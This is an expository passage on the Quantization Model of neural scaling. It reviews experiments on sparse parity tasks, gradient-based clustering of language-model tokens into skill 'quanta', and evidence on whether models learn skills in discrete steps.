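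For α = 0.4, the Domino model predicts learning times proportional to p_k^(−0.71) and an α_S of 0.4. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of −0.81 for learning times, which falls between the two theories' predictions. Liu and colleagues repeated the multitask sparse parity experiment with different settings for how long Adam averages past gradients. The settings changed the exponents for both steps and parameters, and the best settings usually gave results between the two predictions. A measured scaling exponent therefore depends on the optimizer as well as on the use frequencies.

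Liu and colleagues also simulated cases with more skills than parameters, where improving one skill can damage another. Performance on some skills rose and later fell, and on others it ended up worse than guessing. In another of these simulations, the optimizer Lion learned some rare skills completely but failed at some more common ones. QH2 describes the order in which optimally trained networks learn skills, and the simulations suggest that ordinary training can depart considerably from that order.

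### Skills built from other skills

All these tests assume that the skills are independent. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) removed this assumption with compositional multitask sparse parity, in which several control bits can now be on at once. The answer is then the parity of all the relevant bits of the subtasks they select. No two subtasks share a relevant bit. An input with one active control bit is called atomic, and an input with several is called composite.

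Their main experiment had four atomic subtasks, each depending on 4 of 64 bits, and a composite subtask that combined all four and so depended on 16 bits. They trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on equal numbers of samples from the five subtasks, and 27 learned the composite one. They then trained 40 networks on composite samples alone, and none learned the subtask within two billion samples. Most of the successful networks in the first group had needed fewer than 200 million samples, of which only a fifth were composite.

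The result makes sense if the networks used the atomic skills as parts. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose 4. A network that already computes the four atomic parities only has to take the parity of four numbers. Networks with a single hidden layer, which have no second layer to combine the four results, learned the composite subtask less often (19 of 40) and more slowly. They still did better than the networks trained on composite samples alone, so reuse in a later layer cannot be the only benefit of the atomic samples.

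Liu and colleagues ran a useful control for this kind of experiment. Their network learned the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. Performance on the third task began to improve rapidly just after the network had learned the first two. This could have been the Domino effect, since a four-bit parity has a weak gradient at first and the stronger gradients of the other tasks dominate training. But when they replaced the third task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is just as hard but shares no bits with the first two, the network learned it much later. The network must therefore have used the first two skills in some way to learn the parity of bits 1 to 4.

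The basic Quantization Model cannot explain these results. Removing the atomic samples raised the composite subtask's share of the data from 20 to 100 percent, which should have made it faster to learn if only use frequency mattered. The quanta are also harder to count. The composite subtask could be its own quantum, or it could use the four atomic quanta and a fifth that combines them. In the second case, each atomic quantum is also useful on composite samples, so its use frequency is higher than its own subtask's frequency. Michaud and colleagues describe the task as fairly contrived and do not claim that real domains show such strong effects.

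### Skills that share neurons

Michaud and colleagues also used their compositional networks to test whether a quantum is a module. If each skill had its own neurons, one could isolate a skill by deleting every neuron it does not use. They trained networks on two separate families of skills, each with three atomic subtasks and their composite. They then deleted the neurons that mattered least to the first composite subtask, removing as many as they could while still being able to restore the subtask with 1,000 steps of further training. That is too little training to learn the subtask from scratch, so any recovery meant that part of the mechanism had survived.

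Part of the second composite subtask often survived too, although the procedure did nothing to protect it. The two skills shared no relevant bits but partly depended on the same neurons. The overlap varied greatly with the random seed, and in some networks the deletion removed the second skill cleanly.

Michaud and colleagues also separated the skills deliberately. They trained the network further on the first composite subtask, with a penalty that pushes all the weights of an unneeded neuron to zero together. They could then delete more neurons, and the network reliably lost the second skill.

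Two skills can thus be fully distinct in the data, and appear in the loss at different times, without occupying different parts of the network. Quanta could still be units of function, but this is a problem for defining a quantum as a computational module if a module means a removable set of neurons. A search for quanta among neurons could also find different quanta in two networks that perform equally well.

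### Demand and conditional complexity

A theory of learning order has to include both how often a skill is needed and what the network can already do. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, propose such a rule. Take a quantum q that the network has not yet learned, and let I be the set of quanta it has. The demand p_q is the fraction of examples that require q. On those examples the gradient makes some average progress s_q towards q, and on the others the progress is assumed to be negligible. With learning rate η, one training step covers a distance η p_q s_q. If the network has to cover a distance d_q before q works reliably, the learning time is

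T_q ≈ d_q / (η p_q s_q)

Minniti and colleagues call the ratio d_q/s_q the conditional complexity, κ_q(I). It is large when the network has far to go or when the gradient is a poor guide, and it depends on I because existing skills can make a new one easier. The priority of a quantum is then

priority = demand / conditional complexity = p_q / κ_q(I)

and the network tends to learn the quantum with the highest priority next. Their illustration is a network learning the function x^8. Even if every example calls for x^8, it may be easier to learn squaring first and then apply it three times.

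When all quanta have the same conditional complexity, the rule reduces to QH2's ordering by frequency. It also fits the compositional experiment, where a 16-bit parity is extremely complex for an untrained network but fairly simple for one that has already learned the four parts. The rule has two weaknesses. It makes predictions only if the complexity can be estimated without looking at the learning order, and its derivation assumes plain gradient descent, so it leaves out the competition between skills that Liu and colleagues found with Adam.

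Minniti and colleagues tested the rule on hierarchical sparse parity, and also applied their theory to a transformer that writes out numbers in words. In hierarchical sparse parity, the subtasks form trees, and each has its own parity over a few bits. The subtask at the root of a tree returns its parity. Every other subtask combines its own parity with its parent's answer by NAND, which returns 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. For example, if the parent's answer is the parity of bits 1 and 4, the child's could be the NAND of that answer and the parity of bits 2 and 5. With NAND, a part's position in the tree generally affects the answer, whereas in the compositional task all the parts merge into one large parity. The network receives the bits and an arbitrary label for the subtask, but not the tree.

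The first experiment used 64 subtasks without any hierarchy, so that only frequency should matter. Each subtask's loss fell sharply, while the average loss fell over a span about 23 times as broad as a typical subtask's. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, where −1 would mean that the network learned the subtasks exactly in order of frequency. Repetitions with other seeds or other assignments of frequencies gave values between −0.77 and −0.63. Frequency clearly influences the order of learning but doesn't fully determine it, even when the subtasks look equally hard.

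In a hierarchy of 60 subtasks, a subtask's learning time was proportional to its frequency raised to the power −0.98. Each additional level of depth slowed learning by about 14 percent, so complexity had a small effect compared with frequency. Minniti and colleagues note that this is not evidence that the network had to learn parent subtasks first or that it reused their answers.

### A loss curve with exact steps

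Samples that need two quanta should have a loss curve with two steps, and for NAND one can calculate their heights. If both inputs are fair coin tosses, the answer is 1 three quarters of the time, and a network that predicts from this frequency alone has a loss of 0.81 bits. If it learns to compute one input, the average loss falls to 0.5 bits, because the answer is certainly 1 when that input is 0 and still a coin toss when it is 1. With both inputs, the loss is zero.

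Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 32 tasks of this kind, each combining a parity of its own with one shared with other tasks. On the task they highlight, the loss dropped to about 0.5 bits at around step 750, when the network learned the task's own parity. It stayed there until the network learned the shared parity more than 10,000 steps later. This was a single run, and a plateau at the expected loss does not prove that the network computes the two parities separately.

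In this calculation, whichever part the network learns first saves 0.31 bits, and the second saves 0.5. This is awkward for the Quantization Model because it means the saving from a quantum depends on which quanta the network already has. In a polygenic sample, there may therefore be no unique way to divide the improvement among the quanta involved.

### Scaling laws from a tree of skills

The power law in QH3 might also come from a hierarchy of skills. Broadly useful skills would be near the root and specialised ones further out, with many more skills at each successive level but less demand for each. Suppose the number of skills doubles at every level while the demand for each one falls by a factor of about 2.3. Demand then falls as rank to the power −1.2, which is QH3 with α = 0.2. Neither the number of skills nor the demand has to follow a power law in depth, provided that the two change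 at suitably matched rates, but why the rates match would still need explaining.

Minniti and colleagues built the matching into their data and measured the scaling exponents at three values of α. To check the data-scaling results, they fitted the first and second halves of training separately.

| α | Parameter exponent (predicted: α) | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent | Earlier half | Later half |
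|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.203 | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.188 | 0.107 |
| 0.25 | 0.259 | 0.200 | 0.253 | 0.284 | 0.153 |
| 0.339 | 0.320 | 0.253 | 0.288 | 0.434 | 0.116 |

The parameter exponents are close to the predictions, although each comes from ten network widths with one seed. The data exponents look reasonable over the whole period but change a lot within it, so the agreement depends on which part of the curve one fits. Some networks also temporarily forgot subtasks late in training, whereas in the Quantization Model a learned quantum stays learned.

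### The data can change which skill comes first

In the most important experiment, Minniti and colleagues kept the target functions the same and changed only how often each one appeared in the training data. They used two-level trees of parents and children, and trained three networks on each mixture. The table shows how many of 96 children, pooled over the three networks, were learned before their parents.

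| How often a child was queried, relative to its parent | Child learned first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

The priority rule explains the reversal. Learning the parent first makes the child less complex, but if queries for the child are common enough, the higher demand outweighs the extra difficulty of learning it directly. At a ratio of 5, a description in which each subtask is learned directly also fitted the loss curve better (median error 0.070 bits) than one in which a child requires its parent (0.136 bits). Minniti and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut, in which the network learns the child's whole function without building on the parent's.

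The evidence for what happens inside the networks is indirect. At a ratio of 1.1, the two descriptions fit the loss equally well, so learning the parent first is consistent with reuse but does not prove it. A subtask counts as learned when the network answers its queries well, so a network could compute the parent's parity internally as part of the child's answer before it could respond to the parent's own label.

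Still, the order changed although every target function was the same, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed list of quanta determined by the prediction problem alone. If the shortcut interpretation is right, the units change too. One mixture of data leads to a parent skill and a smaller addition that turns it into the child, while another leads to two separate skills that happen to overlap. Whether the parent's and child's queries are instances of a common task for the network would then depend on how often each appeared in training, and the target functions alone would not be enough to determine it.

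## How are quanta found by clustering gradients?

Every sample of multitask sparse parity has control bits that identify its subtask. Ordinary text has no such labels, so Michaud and colleagues tried to recover them from a trained language model. Their method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), computes the gradient of the model's loss on each of many tokens and clusters tokens with similar gradients. If each prediction relied on one quantum and the method worked perfectly, each cluster would contain exactly the tokens that depend on one quantum.

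### Why compare gradients?

Let g_1 and g_2 be the gradients of the loss on two tokens. A small training step on the first token changes the parameters by −η g_1, where η is the learning rate. The loss on the second token then changes by approximately

−η × (g_1 · g_2)

The dot product g_1 · g_2 is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients. When it is positive, a training step on the first token also improves the model's prediction of the second. When it is zero, the step barely changes that prediction, and when it is negative, the step makes the prediction worse.

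Michaud and colleagues reasoned that if a model uses the same module for two predictions, the gradients for both predictions may have similar, nonzero entries for that module's parameters and entries near zero for irrelevant parameters. If the model uses different modules, the large entries will be in different places and the dot product of the gradients will be small.

Comparing gradients is stricter than comparing activations, the numbers that a network's layers pass to one another. The gradient for a layer's weights depends both on the activations that enter the layer and on an error signal that comes back from the output and indicates how the layer's own output should change. In the simplest case, where only one position in the text matters, the dot product of two gradients for a layer is

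(dot product of the incoming activations) × (dot product of the error signals)

Two tokens therefore have similar gradients only if the layer receives similar inputs and should change its output in similar ways.

A gradient measures how small changes to each parameter would affect the loss, which can differ from how much the prediction depends on that parameter. Suppose a component finds the right earlier word and already puts nearly all its weight on it. Small changes to the parameters that select the word then have almost no effect, so their gradient is close to zero even though the prediction depends on them. Two predictions can also use the same component but have opposing gradients. If a component determines whether the model predicts "is" or "are", a change that favours "are" raises the loss on sentences where "is" is correct and lowers it on the others.

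### The procedure, step by step

QDG has six steps:

1. Choose tokens that the model already predicts well.
2. For each token, compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the parameters in the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and the MLP layers, which process each position separately.
3. Divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction matters.
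4. Take the dot product of every pair of normalised gradients. This is the cosine similarity c, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.
5. Convert it to an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(c)/π, which lies between 0 and 1.
6. Apply spectral clustering to the table of similarities, with the number of clusters fixed in advance.

The second step leaves out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors, and the unembedding parameters, which turn vectors back into scores for each token. Both sets are very large, and Michaud and colleagues suspected that their gradients would reflect the input and output tokens more than the computation in between. The step also leaves out the layer-norm parameters, which rescale activations, because in toy experiments their gradients had contained less information about the clusters.

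A made-up model with four parameters is enough to show the arithmetic. Token A is the "07" that follows "06" in a track list, token B is the "4" in a lawyer's numbered list, and token C is the comma after "however".

| Token | Gradient | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4, 0, 0) | 5 |
| B | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | 1 |
| C | (1, 0, 2, 2) | 3 |

A training step on A with a learning rate of 0.001 reduces the loss on B by 0.0048 and the loss on C by 0.003. Judged by these effects, B is not much closer to A than C is, but only because C has a gradient three times as long as B's. Normalising the gradients removes this advantage:

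| Pair | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Angular similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4.8 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| A and C | 3.0 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| B and C | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.59 |

Perpendicular gradients have an angular similarity of 0.5, so C's values mean it has little in common with A or B.

Spectral clustering treats the tokens as a network in which the strength of the link between two tokens is their similarity. It looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Checking every possible division would take far too long, so the algorithm builds a matrix called the graph Laplacian. In the simplest version, a token's diagonal entry is the total strength of its links, and the other entries are the individual link strengths with a minus sign. In the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, strongly linked tokens have similar values, which can serve as coordinates.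 The first eigenvector has the same value for every token, so it can't separate them. In the example, the second has values of 0.43 for A, 0.39 for B and −0.82 for C. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups tokens with nearby coordinates, which puts A and B together and leaves C alone.

### What the clusters contain

Michaud and colleagues applied QDG to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They took 10,000 tokens from the test portion of the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, and kept only tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats. They used this cutoff because a model that predicts a token badly may have no mechanism for it, and because they guessed that tokens with very low loss are more likely to be monogenic.

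They also excluded tokens that the model could predict by copying, meaning those that completed a three-token sequence already in the context. Such tokens are very common and could have crowded out other skills, and in early experiments QDG had trouble putting them in one cluster. This failure is awkward because a known mechanism, the induction circuit, does this kind of copying. QDG probably struggled because induction can copy any token, so the correct outputs have little in common and the error signals differ.

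The main results use 400 clusters, with an average of 25 tokens each. Many, but not all, of the clusters had a recognisable theme. The numbered sequences in Cluster 50 are among the more abstract examples, because the correct token differs from one text to the next. In *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, Michaud described another cluster, in which the model predicts a line break in documents with a maximum line length. To do this well, the model has to track how long the earlier lines were and how much room is left on the current one, a skill that researchers at Anthropic later traced in a much larger model. The correct token in this cluster is always a line break, but many other line breaks have nothing to do with line length, so the output alone does not define the cluster.

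In most clusters, the token to be predicted was always the same. Michaud mentioned one cluster for the "t" in "don't" and another for the comma after "however". When he and his colleagues read through such clusters, they usually found a coherent reason for predicting the token, beyond the shared output. Still, the method probably favours groups with a common output. The error signal depends on which token is correct and passes back from the output through every layer, so the correct token affects the other gradients even when the unembedding gradients are left out.

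Some clusters had no apparent theme, and Michaud called them "junk" in the interview. The algorithm has to put every token in a cluster, including tokens that resemble nothing else in the sample. He said that maybe 200 of the 400 clusters showed identifiable behaviour.

Michaud and colleagues repeated the procedure on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on short children's stories. This time they accepted any token with a loss below 1 bit, and again clustered 10,000 tokens into 400 groups. They print samples from four of them:

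- "time" after "Once upon a";
- a comma after a phrase such as "A few moments later" or "All of a sudden";
- the first word or punctuation of a quotation, after phrases such as "Jack answered";
- a noun that the story has already mentioned, such as the second half of "sunflower" when a girl cycles past the flower she had wanted to touch.

The first cluster reveals very little because stories that begin with identical words produce identical gradients, so any method that compares gradients would group them. The last cluster is much more interesting because the nouns differ and the model has to use the story to predict which one fits.

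### Do the cluster sizes follow the predicted power law?

Under QH3, if every cluster contained the tokens for one quantum, a plot of cluster size against rank on logarithmic axes should be a straight line with slope −(α+1). The scaling exponent measured on the Pythia models is α = 0.083, so the expected slope is about −1.08.

The cluster sizes depend on the number of clusters chosen, and nobody knows the right number. Michaud and colleagues therefore plotted a curve of cluster size against rank for each of many choices and measured the slope of the envelope, the curves' shared outer edge. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the slope was about −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2. They concluded that this result was compatible with the theory, but noted that some of the curves did not look like clean power laws.

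The theory's predictions about scaling depend on α, which is the size of the slope minus 1. The measured slope of −1.24 implies α = 0.24, nearly three times the expected value, even though it differs from the expected slope of −1.08 by only 0.16. The next table shows what the measured slope, and slopes 0.2 to either side of it, would mean for a model's size.

| Slope | Implied α | Increase in parameters that halves the reducible loss |
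|---|---|---|
| −1.04 | 0.04 | about 34 million times |
| −1.083 (expected) | 0.083 | about 4,200 times |
| −1.24 (measured) | 0.24 | about 18 times |
| −1.44 | 0.44 | about 5 times |

A test that cannot distinguish a fivefold increase from a 34-million-fold one says very little about whether the quanta explain the scaling curve.

Michaud and colleagues also ran QDG on a network trained on multitask sparse parity, where they knew the true subtasks. They clustered 10,000 samples that the network predicted almost perfectly. Samples from the same subtask had more similar gradients on average than samples from different subtasks, so the gradients did contain information about the subtasks. But the slope of the envelope was about −1.1, which is too shallow by about 0.3, since the true slope was −1.4. Estimating α from the clusters alone would have given 0.1 instead of 0.4. If the language measurement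 had the same bias, correcting it would give a slope of about −1.5, further from the prediction. However, the bias may not carry over from a one-layer parity network to a transformer.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" measured the error from the clustering itself by replacing the gradients with random vectors. Each of 1,000 artificial subtasks had a random centre, and its samples were that centre plus noise. The size curves looked most like the language model's when the vectors had 1,000 dimensions and the noise was twice as large as the typical entries of the centres. With that much noise, two samples of the same subtask have a cosine similarity of about 0.2. The envelope's slope increased with the true slope but differed from it by around 0.2, which is the source of the stated uncertainty.

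There are also very few tokens in the range where they measured the slope. According to QH3 with α = 0.083, a random sample of 10,000 tokens would include, on average, about five that use the hundredth quantum and less than one that uses the thousandth. Selecting tokens that a small model predicts well raises these numbers somewhat, because it removes tokens that depend on quanta the model has not learned. Even so, 10,000 tokens divided into 1,000 clusters average ten per cluster, so a few misplaced tokens can change a cluster's rank considerably.

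Word frequencies in ordinary text follow a power law with a slope close to −1, and most QDG clusters consist of predictions of a single token. Even a precise slope near −1.08 for the cluster sizes may therefore partly reflect how common the tokens are, whether or not the model has discrete skills.

The expected slope is also uncertain, because the exponent 0.083 describes how the whole mean loss declines, while α in the theory describes the decline of only the reducible part. If text has some irreducible loss, subtracting it would give a larger exponent and a steeper expected slope. Michaud called the agreement "very tentative" in the interview.

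### What the method assumes

QDG puts each token in exactly one cluster, which amounts to assuming that every token is monogenic. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic". If predicting a token depends on two quanta, its gradient may mix two directions, and QDG will put the token in a cluster for one of those quanta or in a cluster of similar mixtures. A cluster of mixtures could look coherent without corresponding to any single quantum.

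The clusters are not evidence that skills are discrete. Spectral clustering divides the tokens into however many groups the user specifies, in this case 400, and would do so even if the gradients varied continuously. Michaud acknowledged in an interview that the procedure itself imposes the discreteness. The method also gives no indication of the right number of clusters. Using fewer will group distinct skills together, and using more may split a single skill into several groups.

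QDG is also limited because it clusters only tokens that one small model already predicts confidently, so it cannot reveal the rarer skills that larger models add. In the Pythia models, tokens with near-zero loss are by far the most common but contribute little to the mean loss, most of which comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. The scaling exponent therefore mainly reflects progress on tokens that QDG leaves out.

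Applying QDG to a larger model takes a lot of memory and computation. The 10,000 gradients contain about 190 billion numbers, or 760 gigabytes at four bytes each, nearly ten times the memory of the GPU that Michaud and colleagues used. Comparing all 50 million pairs took a few hours. For the 6.4-billion-parameter model, the largest in their scaling study, a single gradient would take up about 26 gigabytes. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens, so ten times as many tokens would need a hundred times as many comparisons. Michaud and colleagues describe QDG as neither very principled nor scalable.

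### Looking inside the clusters

QDG does not explain how the model makes the predictions in a cluster. Marks, Rager, Michaud and colleagues (2024) took up that question in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They used Pythia-70M, which is the same model under a name that counts the embedding parameters, and clustered contexts by activations, gradients or both. They then searched automatically for the circuit behind each of thousands of clusters.

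Their circuits consist of features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features, many of which people can interpret. To measure how much a feature contributes to a prediction, one can set its activation a to zero and see how the loss m changes. Doing this separately for every feature would be slow, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effect from gradients. The simplest estimate is

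change in loss ≈ −a × ∂m/∂a

They used a more accurate version that computes the gradient at ten points between zero and the feature's actual activation. For each cluster, they averaged the effects over all the texts and kept the features and connections with the largest averages.

Two of the clusters combine several mechanisms. In Cluster 382, the model continues a sequence. Some features respond to succession in general, but others respond to a narrow pattern such as "A3 … A", where the next token should be 4. In that case, one feature detects that A appeared earlier and copies information about the 3 that followed it, and a succession feature then turns this into a 4. In Cluster 475, the model predicts "to" before a verb. One feature promotes "to" after words that can take an infinitive, such as "want". Another is active on the object of a verb or preposition and promotes "to" after it.

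Cluster 382 closely resembles the numbered sequences in Cluster 50 and comes from the same model. The result is therefore a reason not to assume that the track list and the court opinion share a mechanism just because their gradients are similar. It also shows two computations, copying and succession, working together on a single token, which a method that assigns each token to one quantum cannot represent. Someone labelling both clusters by hand might have made the same mistake, since "continuing a sequence" and "predicting 'to'" both sound like single skills.

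Marks and colleagues present these clusters as examples, so they do not show how often a cluster mixes mechanisms. Averaging over a cluster can also produce a list of features that includes some that matter only for a few of the texts. The autoencoders miss 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations, and the circuits include this remainder as uninterpretable components. Marks and colleagues call evaluating the clusters and their circuits an important open problem.

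Other researchers have used a cluster as a ready-made dataset. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) takes its succession examples from Cluster 382 and traces which earlier features activate one particular feature in an attention layer, rather than looking for the features that make the model predict the next number. Clusters can be useful even if they do not correspond to quanta, because they supply natural examples of a behaviour without anyone having to define the behaviour or write the examples by hand.

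### Using more than the final gradient

A gradient from a finished model doesn't show when the model learned to make a prediction. One alternative is to group tokens by how their loss changed during training. On a synthetic reasoning task with known skills, *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) found that grouping examples by their losses across several training runs recovered the skills with 61.0 percent accuracy, compared with 38.4 percent for the best method based on embeddings.

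Clustering loss curves can miss a skill if the model learns it at the same time as others. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) demonstrates this with a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. The four digits of the answer had clearly different loss curves, so clustering separated them. Carrying from one column to the next is also a skill, but it affects several digits and has no distinctive loss curve. Even in the cluster where carries were most common, only 51 percent of the examples involved one.

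The paper's own method, POLCA, uses gradients to find directions in parameter space, splits the change in each token's loss among them, and clusters tokens by how their loss falls along each direction. On an addition task, this did recover carrying. A token's loss can fall along one direction when the model learns its digit and along another when the model learns to carry, so the method can handle a prediction that needs both skills. Because the task's skills were known in advance, it is a better test of the method than reading through clusters of ordinary text, but addition has far fewer skills than language.

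In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) moved further from QDG by replacing gradients with what they call susceptibilities. They start from a trained model and sample many slightly different settings of its parameters, favouring settings that still predict text well. Across these samples, they measure how the behaviour of each component, such as an attention head, varies together with the loss on a given token. This gives each token a short list of numbers, one per component, that approximate how each component would respond if that token became slightly more common in the training data.

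Gordon and colleagues computed these lists for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, 78 times as many as in the QDG experiment. QDG would have needed about 6,000 times as many comparisons as it did in that experiment, so they instead linked each token only to its nearest neighbours. They then searched for groups with low conductance, meaning that few of a group's links lead outside it. This method finds well-separated groups one at a time, so nobody has to choose the number of groups beforehand. They found 510 clusters that they considered interpretable.

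Many of these clusters also have a single output token, including seven of the twelve highlighted groups. But the method can separate different uses of the same token, such as the asterisk for multiplication and the asterisk for emphasis in formatted text, or the decimal point and the full stop after a mathematical statement. Other clusters group different tokens with a similar role, such as "thus" and "therefore", or "True" and "False". Half of the clusters matched a feature from sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M.

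Their theory describes the data as a set of patterns, which they call modes, and a token's susceptibilities as a weighted sum of the model's responses to those modes. It does not require each token to have one cause, and most tokens involve a mixture of modes. A cluster forms when many tokens share a mode that is strong in the data and that the model responds to strongly. This resembles the account of polygenic samples, except that the modes come from a mathematical decomposition of the text's statistics and need not be discrete skills.

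Gordon and colleagues also found that the 510 clusters remained coherent in other Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so the clusters are unlikely to be accidents of one very small network. This doesn't show that the larger models use the same mechanisms. The weights in the theory depend only on the data, so two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities in any model that has learned the relevant patterns, however it computes its predictions.

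## Do language models learn their skills in discrete steps?

Clusters cannot show whether skills are discrete, because QDG would divide the tokens into groups even if they were not. The loss on individual tokens is more direct evidence. Michaud and colleagues recorded it for about 10 million tokens from the Pile's test set, using seven Pythia models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings). The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size and changed little otherwise, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes.

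The distribution of losses also differs from what the simplest version of the theory predicts. If every token had loss b before the network learned its quantum and loss a afterwards, a histogram of the losses would have two peaks, and larger models would have more tokens in the peak at the lower loss. Losses on multitask sparse parity do form two peaks, near 1 bit and near zero. In the Pythia models, losses near zero are the most common, and even more common in larger models, but there is no second peak.

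The missing peak is evidence only against the version of the hypothesis in which every token starts from the same loss. A network that lacks a quantum might give the correct token a probability of one in ten or one in ten thousand, a loss of 3.3 or 13.3 bits. Discrete gains from such different starting losses would not produce a second peak.

The sharp drops are also ambiguous, because neighbouring models in the series differ in size by a factor of about 2.6 on average. A loss that declined steadily as model size doubled could therefore look like a single step.

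### Gradual curves as sums of small steps

The theory explains a gradual curve by calling the token polygenic, meaning that predicting it depends on many skills. But enough small steps can approximate any falling curve, so every token that improves with scale fits the theory. Michaud worries that this adds epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers put into planetary orbits to match the observed motions. He and his colleagues had already conceded in 2023 that gradual scaling seems typical of language models, and that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation than many hidden steps.

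Benchmarks raise the same difficulty. In the Quantization Model, performance on a benchmark jumps if the relevant quanta are close together in the Q Sequence and improves gradually if they are far apart. Either result fits the model unless we know the quanta's positions in advance. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast a capability by estimating how often the skill would help prediction in the training text. That would test the model, but it requires measuring use frequency independently of the loss curve.

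The theory implies that when a model acquires a quantum, the loss should fall at the same time on all of the many tokens that quantum helps with, including polygenic ones. A list of tokens that share a quantum would therefore predict when their losses fall together, even if each token's own curve looks smooth.

### Can the metric create a jump?

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many emergent abilities are artefacts of how researchers score them. Suppose that a task requires a ten-token answer and gives credit only if every token is right, and that the loss per token halves whenever the model becomes ten times larger.

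| Relative model size | Loss per token | Probability of getting one token right | Probability of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 25% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1 bit | 50% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.5 bits | 71% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.25 bits | 84% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.125 bits | 92% | 42% |
| 100,000 | 0.0625 bits | 96% | 65% |

On a test with 100 questions, the two smallest models would probably score zero and the largest about 65. The ability would seem to appear around the third or fourth model, although the loss per token improved at the same rate throughout.

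This explanation cannot account for the sharp drops in the Pythia curves, because those curves show the loss on a single token and involve no pass mark. It is a bigger problem for the quantization hypothesis when applied to jumps in benchmark scores, which the hypothesis was partly meant to explain.

Multiple-choice tests are the basis of a reply. A model first learns that the answer to such a question is one of the listed letters, and spreads its probability over all of them. Only later does the probability move to the right one. With four options, the numbers might look like this:

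| What the model has learned | Probability of each wrong letter | Probability of the right letter | Loss on the right letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the format nor the answer | 1% | 1% | 6.6 bits |
| The format | 25% | 25% | 2 bits |
| The format and the answer | 3% | 91% | 0.1 bits |

Most of the fall in the loss comes from learning the format, which leaves the model no better at choosing between the four letters. A steady decline in the loss on the right answer is therefore poor evidence that the model was gradually learning to answer the question, since that ability may improve later and more abruptly. The improvement shows up in the right letter's share of the probability given to all four letters, which stays at 25 percent through the first stage and then rises to 91 percent. Whether that rise is sudden or slow still has to be measured.

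### Drops that vanish under other seeds

Each point on a Pythia token's curve comes from one training run. Training starts from random parameters set by a number called the seed, so a different seed gives a somewhat different model. Michaud and colleagues warned that some of the sharp drops might only be noise from the choice of seed.

Michaud later checked this on Pythia-160m, using versions trained with other seeds. Many of the apparently sharp drops vanished, but some remained. Selection probably explains part of the result, because searching millions of curves for the sharpest ones will turn up some in which a particular model happened to do unusually well on one token.

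A drop can also vanish because the other seeds failed to learn the skill. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the results fell into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. On a similar counting task, with the same data and training settings, one seed gave a sudden jump as model size increased and another gave a nearly straight line.

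They checked whether the two groups resulted from the scoring method. They scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which changes continuously, unlike exact-match accuracy. The results still formed two groups. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success.

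The mean loss across seeds can fall smoothly even when each training run either fully learns a skill or doesn't learn it at all. This complicates a test that Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. They suggested training several seeds at each model size to see whether the mean loss falls smoothly or in discrete steps. But if 30 percent of runs succeed at one size, 60 percent at the next and 90 percent at the one after, and every success means the same accuracy, the mean accuracy rises in a straight line although no run has partly learned the skill. Detecting discrete learning therefore requires looking at how the results are distributed across seeds.

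Zhao and colleagues did find a sharp threshold at small sizes. No model with fewer than three layers, or with only one attention head per layer, learned to handle the longer sums. Above that minimum, some runs succeeded, but most succeeded only at considerably larger sizes. This fits QH1, since each run either has the skill or lacks it. It fits QH2 less well, because a fixed sequence implies that a skill arrives at a definite size, whereas above the minimum a larger size only made learning the skill more likely.

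Their test on a real language model is less direct, because training one from scratch 80 times would cost too much. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and reset the weights in its last attention layer and output layer to random values. They then continued training it on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, using 80 random seeds for each mixture.

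With 5 percent MMLU data, most runs scored close to zero because they did not produce a valid answer letter. With 10 percent, one group of runs stayed near zero and another scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four letters. With more than 20 percent MMLU data, all 80 runs scored around or above the level of guessing. The distribution of losses across the 10 percent runs also had two peaks, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B had no failing group with the same mixture.

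The two groups differ mainly in answer format. The experiment is good evidence that a model can either have or lack this simple skill, but it provides little evidence on whether the model acquires the knowledge behind the answers in the same way. The rest of the network had also already been fully pretrained, so the models were relearning something that most of their parameters still supported.

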